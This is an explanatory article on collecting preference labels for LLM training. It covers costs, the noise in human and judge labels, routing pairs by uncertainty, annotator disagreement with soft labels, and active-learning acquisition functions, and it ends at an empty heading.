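# Routing preference labels between human annotators and LLM judges by estimated uncertainty

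## What a preference label is and who can supply it

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies and researchers who build large language models (LLMs) train on these labels because almost anybody can tell which of two explanations is clearer or which of two emails is more tactful, even though nobody can write down a formula for those qualities. The labels originally had to come from people, but a second LLM now often supplies them at around a hundredth of the price, with different mistakes. Routing combines the two sources. For each pair of answers, a rule called the router uses an estimate of how uncertain the LLM's label is to decide whether to accept it or pay a person for a better one.

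### One pair, from prompt to training

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. Answer A is that bread goes stale as its starch recrystallises, which happens fastest just above freezing, and answer B is that dry air is the cause. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, and the simplest label is the letter an annotator picks.

Careful projects collect more than a choice between A and B. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people score each pair on a six-step scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no option for a tie, and justify the score in a sentence or two. They then averaged the three scores that agreed most closely. The resulting label is still relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not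 be correct, only better than the other.

The usual next step is to train a reward model on the labels. This is a language model with an extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

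If the bread answers score r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. The gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.27 for label A and 0.73 for label B. If A is correct, a mistaken label therefore has almost three times as much effect on the score gap as a correct one.

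In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer against the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

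### People, judges and reward models

A trained reward model can also label new pairs by scoring each answer and choosing the one with the higher score, though some reward models compare the two answers directly. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to choose the better answer, often after writing out some reasoning. Labels from people cost far more than labels from either kind of model.

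Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an LLM label costs less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar ratio. It divides the $60,000 or more that an earlier project spent on crowdworkers by that project's 39,000 to 45,000 samples, which gives roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and compares this with $0.010 to $0.019 for a synthetic pair. The synthetic figure includes writing the conversation and both answers as well as judging them. The human figure comes from a 2022 publication and covers only labour, so it is probably low for specialised labelling.

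The cost of a label depends on who compares the answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, valued lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour and put the total at about $48,500 for 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 scores against a marking scheme. That averages about $16 a judgement, though the pairwise judgements took less than half as long as the scores. *Metric Match* (2026) puts oncologists' time at up to $500 an hour. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports only 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cent per GPT-5.2 label, but for marking hate speech in TikTok comments, which is much less work than comparing two long answers. Quoted prices also leave out the cost of discarded work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a language-annotation study, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers paid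 everyone and kept only some of the work.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a reward model uses over a hundred times less computation than an LLM judge of similar size, since it needs the equivalent of one generated token where a judge may write hundreds. The saving in time can be smaller. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model processed 2,985 pairs in 107 seconds, and that the run took 1,113 seconds when every pair also went to the judge DeepSeek-R1. Much of that tenfold gap comes from a cap of 200 judge requests a minute, so it reflects the study's hosting as much as the speed of judges in general.

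People are roughly another 10 to 100 times slower. The annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples for the labelling alone. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded. The delay matters because developers want labels on answers from the current version of their model. A human label that arrives next week can still be used to build a dataset, but it is nearly useless in a training run that needs a score immediately.

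Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic labels are low-noise and high-bias. Averaging over more labels reduces noise but not bias. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts on each pair from their labelling judge, with the answers in random order, and on average 92% of the helpfulness verdicts matched the judge's own majority, which indicates very little noise. A judge this consistent can still be biased. On the 30 pairs where *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges with human readers, four of five judges favoured markdown formatting by 17 to 40 percentage points more than the people did, and collecting more verdicts from such a judge would not remove that preference. Human labels are only relatively low-bias, since Lambert also lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway human annotators.

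Agreement rates show how noisy human preference labels are. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60% of 50 summary comparisons, while a judge agreed with individual annotators 66% to 78% of the time. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found 62% to 80% agreement between a judge and individual people on cooking and engineering questions, where people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time on average. In these small samples, then, the judges agreed with a given person about as often as another person did.

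A judge's agreement with a human majority is not directly comparable to the agreement between two people, because one person can match the majority more often than they match another person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed only 56% of the time on a subjective task, and the judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. If people split two to one on every pair, two random people would agree 5/9 of the time, about 56%, but a single person would match the majority 67% of the time. A fairer comparison for the judge's 72% is then something like 67%. Likewise, the 75.3% match between GPT-5-Thinking and the majority of three experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) is hard to interpret without knowing how often one expert would match that majority.

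Reward models fail mostly on pairs unlike their training data and on pairs where style favors the worse answer. Wang and colleagues' English reward model preferred a concise good answer to a concise bad one 84.6% of the time, but to a long bad one only 59.8% of the time. On the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the worse answer has the more impressive length or formatting, Xu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 46.6% for a leading reward model, which is below chance, and 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

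An LLM judge is sometimes a worse labeller than a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested both kinds of model on the same questions, and the top reward model averaged 84.1%, against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. On mathematics, Gemini did better, scoring 89.8% to the reward model's 77.6%. A router that always treats the more expensive model as the stronger one will therefore sometimes pay more for a worse label.

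### Two pairs with the same 50%

Now take two pairs for which a reward model returns a probability of exactly 0.5. In the first, the prompt asks how to adjust the dose of an uncommon drug for a patient on dialysis, and the answers give different doses. Nearly every renal pharmacist would pick the same one, but the reward model's training data held nothing of the kind. In the second, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, both poems are competent, and readers split down the middle. ("Which poem is better?" is one of the examples in *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, of a question with no right answer.)

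The dosing pair shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data, so more data can reduce it. The poem pair shows aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the labels themselves and remains even with more training data.

The two 50% predictions call for different action because a label changes the prediction for the pharmacists but not for the poems. Suppose the share of pharmacists who prefer A is equally likely to be 95% or 5%, so the prediction is 50%. If one pharmacist's label is A, then by Bayes' rule the probability of the 95% case rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the chance that the next pharmacist also picks A becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. For the poems, the router's owner already knows the share is 50%, so the prediction for the next reader stays at 50% after one label or a hundred. Treating one label as a win for poem A would also train the model to predict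 a preference that readers as a group do not have.

A Bradley-Terry probability cannot show whether a pair is uncertain because it is unlike the training data or because human preference itself is uncertain, since equal scores give 0.5 in both cases. The router therefore needs a second number. Xu and colleagues estimate how far a pair lies from the training data and use only that estimate to decide which pairs to send to the judge. They argue that a stronger judge may add little when human preference itself is uncertain.

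Real pairs are rarely this clear-cut, and human disagreement does not prove that a pair is a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest annotators differed by more than two steps, suggesting that either the task was too subjective or some annotators had missed something important. Finding a better annotator is the right response in the second case but a waste of money in the first.

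### What a router can do with a pair

The router has four options. It can accept the model's label, which costs almost nothing and suits pairs that resemble the training data and have a clear winner. It can pass the pair to a stronger judge, as in Xu and colleagues' system. It can buy one or more human labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), an LLM labels first, a reward model's scores help locate the pairs it probably got wrong, and people correct those pairs. Or the router can keep the disagreement as data, for instance as a soft label (a proportion such as 0.5 in place of a winner). The dosing question should go to a judge with the relevant knowledge or to a pharmacist. The poems fit the last option, provided there is evidence that readers' preferences differ.

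Three human labels at $1.30 each on 10,000 pairs cost $39,000. Suppose, using made-up proportions, that the router instead accepts the reward model's label on 8,000 pairs, sends 1,500 to an LLM judge at one cent each, and buys three human labels for each of the other 500. The judge then costs $15 and the human labels cost $1,950. Human labels still make up nearly all of the cost, so the budget depends on how many pairs go to people, and a lower judge price would save little.

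The cheaper dataset may still be poor, and one result looks discouraging. Banerjee and colleagues spent a fixed $13,000 on blends of human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data, and the blends almost never beat the better of the two pure sources. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarization, the blends won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run. An LLM judge decided those comparisons, which may favour LLM-labelled data. More importantly, the blends combined separate datasets by budget share, and nobody chose which pairs a person should label. The result is decent evidence against mixing sources blindly, but it leaves routing largely untested.

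The ideas behind routing are much older than LLMs. In active learning, an algorithm ranks unlabelled examples by an acquisition function, such as the model's lack of confidence or the disagreement within a committee of models, to pick which ones an expert should label next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems from 2020 onwards that choose preference queries this way. The purpose of active learning is to improve the model that does the choosing, whereas routing may only need to produce a good label for the current pair.

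That second aim is closer to the work on classifiers that abstain. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition, showed in 1970 that if the penalty is 1 for an error and d for refusing to answer, the best policy is to refuse whenever the most likely class has a probability below 1 − d. If the penalty for a wrong label is ten times that for a human check, this means accepting only labels with at least 90% confidence. Chow's rule treats the penalty for refusing as given and doesn't account for how well the human would do. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel added that in 2018 under the name "learning to defer". Their system uses the expert's own error rate and hands over a case when the expert is likely to do better, which would not be true of any expert on the goldfish poems.

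## Deciding what counts as the right label when people disagree

To tune a router, its owner has to count the wrong labels it accepts, and so has to decide what makes a label wrong. This is easy for the dialysis dose but harder for a pair of answers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quote in *Diverging Preferences*, where the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Answer A goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, while answer B takes 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. Suppose six out of ten people prefer A, four prefer B, and an LLM judge picks A with 90% confidence.

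### Three possible targets

If the target is the majority label, the right answer is A and the judge gets full marks.

If the target is the distribution of human labels, the correct share for A is 60%, and the judge's 90% is 30 points too high. A second judge that gave A 45% would be wrong about the majority but only 15 points from the human share. The two targets therefore rank these judges in opposite orders.

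If the target is the separate views of identified groups, the 6–4 count leaves out how each group voted. Say five of the ten people read the answers on a phone and preferred B by four to one, while the five who read them at a desk all preferred A. The judge's label, A, matches all five desk readers but only one phone reader. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a real gap between groups, with GPT-4's labels matching those of trained in-house annotators 64% of the time and those of annotators from the general public 44% of the time.

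The labels the router should collect depend on the target. If the target is the majority label, the router can accept the judge's choice when the estimated uncertainty about which side most people take is low. If the target is the views of different groups, it needs labels from members of each group and a record of who gave which label. If the target is the distribution of labels, it needs several human labels or a model that predicts the shares well, and polling more judges is a poor substitute. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 language models on three language-inference tasks for which many people had labelled every item. The models' pooled votes came about as close to the human shares as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would, depending on the task. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised the highest figure only to about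 4.0.

The choice of target label can also change which judge looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method, agreement with a single aggregated human label, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's method.

Their main complaint is about forced choice, where a rater who finds both options reasonable still has to pick one. They write the observed shares as

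$$O = F(E\,\theta)$$

where θ holds the share of raters who would accept only A, only B or both after careful reading, E describes their lapses of attention, and F describes how they choose when they would accept both. Ignore lapses, and suppose that all ten necklace raters would accept either answer but lean towards the longer one 60% of the time. The expected split is 6–4. It is also 6–4 if six people reject B outright and four reject A, so the count alone cannot separate indifference from a real dispute. Letting raters mark both answers as acceptable would separate them.

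### How often people disagree, and over what

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They called a pair divided if annotators preferred different answers, but did not count pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

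To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset that annotators had disagreed on and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then applied the categories to 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's κ of almost 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
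|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Meaning of an underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, noticed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

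Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and little from annotator error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the coders inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators for their reasons, and they coded only divided pairs. Many pairs on which people agree also contain one long answer and one short one. People could have disagreed about a difference in length, but its presence doesn't prove that it caused the split.

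### How reward models and judges treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that small gaps between ordinary reward models' scores for two answers did not identify the pairs that divided annotators. Ranking pairs from smallest gap to largest gave an AUROC, the chance that a random divided pair ranks above a random undivided one, of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A router that escalates pairs with small score gaps would therefore accept a reward model's label on divided pairs about as readily as on the others.

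The researchers did better with models that predict a spread of opinion. Their mean-variance model gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training fits the distributions to the shares of annotators who reported a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. The model flags a pair as divided when

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

is low, with λ tuned on separate data. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. A model that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even that would rank an undivided pair above a divided one about a third of the time, which is too often for the flag to decide on its own where a pair goes.

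The LLM judge in the same study could declare a tie, but it was not much more likely to do so when people disagreed. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs with a clear human preference and 73.8% of the divided pairs, compared with 42.6% of the pairs that most people called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 64.6% of the clear pairs and 57.3% of the divided pairs, a modest difference.

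When people disagreed about whether a model should answer a risky request or refuse it, the judge also tended to choose compliance. It chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Accepting its labels on such pairs would set a policy of favoring compliance that nobody had decided on.

These experiments used models from 2024, and the reward models the researchers trained had only 8 billion parameters. Newer work on a different task is no more encouraging. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using labels that preserved disagreement. The models' AUROC for identifying contested comments was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency baseline.

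### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

More labels show that raters are divided on a pair but not why. If all ten necklace raters really preferred A but each had a 20% chance of picking the wrong letter, about 9% of such pairs would split 6–4. With a hundred raters and the same error rate, a 60–40 split would be almost impossible, but few projects can afford a hundred labels for one pair.

Asking the same person twice measures how consistent their preferences are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

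Ignoring ties, 68% is the rate we would expect if everyone had a usual choice on each pair and made it 80% of the time, because two labels from one person would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would also match only 68% of the time. Different people agreed at a similar rate, 69% to 77%, on the cooking and engineering questions, so inconsistency within each person may explain much of the apparent disagreement between them. The 68% was measured with only ten participants, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and they were judging personalised answers, which may be unusually hard to compare.

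Some labels may not reflect an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. They relied on their own reading of cases they had selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions are weak evidence about preference labels in general.

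Repeated pairs can also reveal inattentive annotators, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators this way. It makes sense to repeat pairs with a clear winner, since even conscientious people change their minds about close ones. But repeating pairs cannot detect a stable difference in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always reads "helpful" as informative and another who always reads it as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test and keep disagreeing until someone rewrote the instructions.

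Written reasons help to separate mistakes from defensible views. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of statements by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators read everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and marked the ones that made sense. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, but 37.6% of the pairs had at least one label that none of the annotators who gave it still defended. For example, one annotator had first decided that a newspaper price of "5 or 6 cents" implied a cost of up to $5.

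Removing the disowned labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained. Mistakes and real disagreement were therefore both common, at least in this sample, drawn from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some people may also have given up a reasonable view after reading a more persuasive one. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all annotators. That is too long for every pair in a large dataset, but a project could do it for a few hundred disputed pairs to learn whether mistakes or differences of opinion are the bigger problem.

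When people may disagree because a prompt is underspecified, a project can add the missing instruction and ask them again. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes what such a server does, while the other acts as the server and shows a command line. If people agree once the prompt specifies which kind of answer to give, the ambiguity caused the disagreement, and each interpretation can become its own prompt with a clear label.

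### What to do with a divided pair

Dropping a preference pair is reasonable when the prompt makes no sense or nobody can defend the labels. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement. But dropping every pair that divided annotators would have removed 24% to 39% of the data in Zhang and colleagues' study, including most of the evidence about when people find a refusal acceptable and how long they think a response should be.

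Recording a disputed pair as a tie keeps it in the dataset but loses the size of the majority, since a 6–4 split gets the same label as a 5–5 split. A tie is also a better label for two poems that readers like equally than for a refusal that half of readers find responsible and half find insulting.

A soft label keeps the proportion. If q is the share of people who chose A and p is the reward model's probability for A, the loss is

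$$L = -\left[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

For the necklace pair, q = 0.6. If the model predicts p = 0.9, the loss is −[0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.1], or 0.98. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6. At that minimum, the score gap between the answers is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is p − q. At p = 0.9, the soft label gives a derivative of 0.3, so training narrows the gap, whereas the majority label A (q = 1) would give −0.1 and widen it.

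Training on the ten votes one by one gives the same average loss, because six terms of −log p and four of −log(1 − p), divided by ten, add up to the formula above. This helps explain a disappointing result in Zhang and colleagues' study. Training an ordinary reward model on every vote in MultiPref lowered its average probability for the preferred answer on agreed pairs from 0.79 to 0.67. But its AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.44, no better than the 0.46 of the model trained on majority labels. A single score gap can represent a 60% share, but it cannot distinguish near-indifference among everyone from two camps with strong, opposite views.

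Soft labels can still improve the final language model. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that they beat binary labels in direct preference optimization. The best results came from a loss that uses a weighted geometric average of the two answers' likelihoods. The formula above, which mixes the losses for A and B in proportion, matched people's preference shares more closely but produced worse text. Anyone who stores soft labels should therefore also test the training loss.

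Results from other labelling tasks are mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, found that soft labels raised the share of implicit cases a model caught from 0.608 to 0.706. The comparison also changed the training objective, so the gain may not come from the labels alone. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, soft labels improved the match with annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. Soft labels could therefore do more harm than good in a preference dataset where annotators agree on 60% to 75% of the pairs.

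The remaining option is to model annotators or groups separately, for example with a shared model and one output layer per annotator. This requires enough labels from each person, and the average annotator labelled about 225 pairs in MultiPref but only 75 in HelpSteer2. It also requires people to differ in ways a model can learn. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators on the VariErr items, then asked another model to match each imitation to one of the four people, and the matches were only moderately better than chance. Larger groups with a known difference, such as specialists and the public, are probably a more realistic target. Someone must still decide whose view the finished model should follow, or how to combine the views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a question for voting theory.

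### Noise or information?

Many reward-modelling projects treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each pair has a better answer, which annotators sometimes miss and a majority vote recovers. The 68% repeat rate supports this view, and so does one of Zhang and colleagues' results. On MultiPref, the ordinary reward model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the one trained on every vote, so discarding the minority votes did not reduce accuracy there.

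Averaging annotators' labels works only if their errors cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they may not in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the 13-point gap could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

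*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues the opposing view, that where people really differ, the correct label is the distribution of their answers. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the longer answer on each of 1,000 pairs. Majority labels would record the longer answer as the winner every time, and a reward model trained on them would learn a near-certain rule from a mild preference. Adding annotators would not fix this, because it would only make the majority labels more certain.

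That distortion is a good reason to keep the shares for differences of length, format and refusal policy. For the dialysis dose, a soft label of 0.6 would just preserve four people's mistakes. A project with both kinds of pair can put off part of the decision by storing every vote with an annotator code and a reason. It can later compute a majority label, a soft label or group shares from those votes, but it cannot recover the votes from a majority label.

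## Choosing which pairs are worth labelling at all

After settling on a target label, a project still has far more pairs than it can afford to label. Ten answers to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, and thirty answers make 435. Active preference learning uses the current model to help choose which pairs to label, in the hope that a few thousand well-chosen pairs will be as useful as tens of thousands chosen at random. This choice is separate from routing, because a pair can be valuable for training even if a cheap model would label it correctly. It is also separate from finding pairs that a judge has labelled wrongly.

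### The loop

The procedure repeats four steps for each batch of prompts. A language model generates several answers to each prompt, an acquisition function scores the candidate pairs, an annotator labels the highest-scoring ones, and the developers retrain the model on all labels collected so far. The retrained model then supplies the scores for the next batch.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, began each round with 500 prompts and ten answers to each, which gave 22,500 candidate pairs. They labelled between 125 and 1,000 of these. Their reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a prompt and its answer), so retraining took only minutes. Their best methods improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Frequent retraining is hard to arrange with human annotators, since a vendor that delivers labels weekly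 for six weeks allows at most six rounds.

In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues proposed an acquisition function for preference learning, which is a rule for choosing the next pair to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) lists Mehta and colleagues (2023) among the first to formalise active learning for RLHF. Muldrew and colleagues adapted active learning to DPO in 2024. In DPO, an answer's implicit score is how much training has raised its log-probability. Of two later methods, APO, by Das and colleagues, picks the pair whose features leave the model most uncertain, and ActiveDPO, by Lin and colleagues, picks pairs that would change the model in directions that earlier labels have not covered.

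### Acquisition functions

The simplest acquisition function is predictive entropy. If p is the model's probability that people prefer answer A, the score is

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the model is certain. Choosing the pair with the smallest reward margin, |r(A) − r(B)|, gives exactly the same ranking, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns a zero margin into p = 0.5 and moves p further from 0.5 as the margin grows. So does the product p(1 − p), which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use as an approximation to information gain. With a single reward model, these are three names for one rule.

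Expected information gain requires several plausible models, for instance K reward models with different random starting weights. If model k gives A a probability of p_k and the average is p̄, the score is

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty within each model. The difference is large only when the models contradict each other, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues proposed this function under the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

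Fisher-information design scores a whole batch instead of one pair at a time. Let d be the difference between the two answers' features, meaning the numbers that enter the reward model's last layer. A batch C has the information matrix

$$F(C)=\sum_{i\in C}p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}$$

and D-optimal design, the version that Shen and colleagues recommend, picks the batch for which the determinant of F is largest. Suppose the only features are length and accuracy, and every p is 0.5. Two pairs that each differ by one unit of length give a determinant of zero. One pair that differs in length and another that differs in accuracy give 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the rule favours the more varied batch. The factor p(1 − p) also steers it away from foregone conclusions, which Shen and colleagues compare to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. In a second version, they add the information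 from past labels to F. A pair then scores low if earlier labels already cover its features, even when p is 0.5.

The last approach looks for a large predicted quality gap, the opposite of a small margin. It rests on a hypothesis from Geng and colleagues (2025) that the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters more for training than how good either one is. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, turn this into a rule called DeltaUCB, which selects the pair with the highest value of

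$$r(A)-r(B)+\beta(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

Here r is an answer's average score across an ensemble of reward models, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. This σ measures disagreement among models, unlike the σ in Zhang and colleagues' formula. A related rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws rewards at random from the ensemble's range of plausible values. It pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another.

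### Three pairs in three different orders

Suppose a committee of two equally plausible reward models compares three pairs of answers. For the two dialysis doses, the models give answer A probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 of being preferred. For the two goldfish poems, both models give 0.50. For the last pair, a correct answer about stale bread and an irrelevant one, they give the correct answer 0.97 and 0.95.

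| Pair | Entropy of the average | Information gain | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish poems | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialysis doses | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Stale bread | 0.17 | 0.001 | 3.21 |

A project that can afford only one label would label the poems if it selects by entropy, the doses if it selects by information gain, and the bread answers if it looks for a large gap.

The poems are a poor choice if readers split evenly, since one more vote would not change the prediction. The doses are the natural choice for improving the reward model. But their information gain depends on the committee, and it would have been close to zero if both models had confidently picked the same wrong dose. The bread label would hardly change a reward model that already predicts 0.96. It could still be useful in DPO, because the language model may not yet have learned to write the good answer and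 avoid the bad one.

A rule's name doesn't reliably show which pairs it selects. One stage of Muldrew and colleagues' method ranks pairs by the model's certainty about the preference. *CoAct* (2026) describes this stage as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, but Shen and colleagues and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describe it as selecting those with the largest reward differences. In the table, one reading would select the poems and the other the bread answers, so anyone comparing published results should check the formula.

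### When more certainty is not worth buying

Zhao and Jun object to acquisition functions that measure only how uncertain a reward gap is. Suppose the confidence interval for the gap r(A) − r(B) runs from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.5 to 0.7 for another. A rule that picks the widest interval would label the first pair, even though its interval lies entirely above zero. A is already the likely winner there, and further labels would only refine the size of its lead. The second pair's interval includes zero, so its winner is still in doubt.

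Their score is half the interval's width minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. The wide interval scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrow one scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the narrow one comes first. The rule favours uncertain estimates and small gaps.

An artificial case from their paper shows how many labels this can save. There are d comparisons, and a label for one reveals nothing about the others. One comparison has a small true gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Finding the winner when the gap is ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. A rule based only on the width keeps labelling all d comparisons at similar rates until the hard one is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each easy comparison once its winner is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, leaving out constants and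 logarithmic factors.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. The main term in their more elaborate algorithm's label count is within a constant factor of this bound. By their formula, the constant is about 2.6 if no pair is more lopsided than 95 to 5.

The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie and aims to find the majority's choice on every pair, so near-ties need very many labels. A 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04 and a 60–40 split to a gap of 0.41, so the 51–49 pair needs about a hundred times as many labels to find the winner. If the target is the distribution of labels, most of those labels are wasted, because a soft label of 0.5 would be almost exactly right. A project that applies this rule to pairs like the poems needs some way to stop labelling them.

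### Evidence that selection helps

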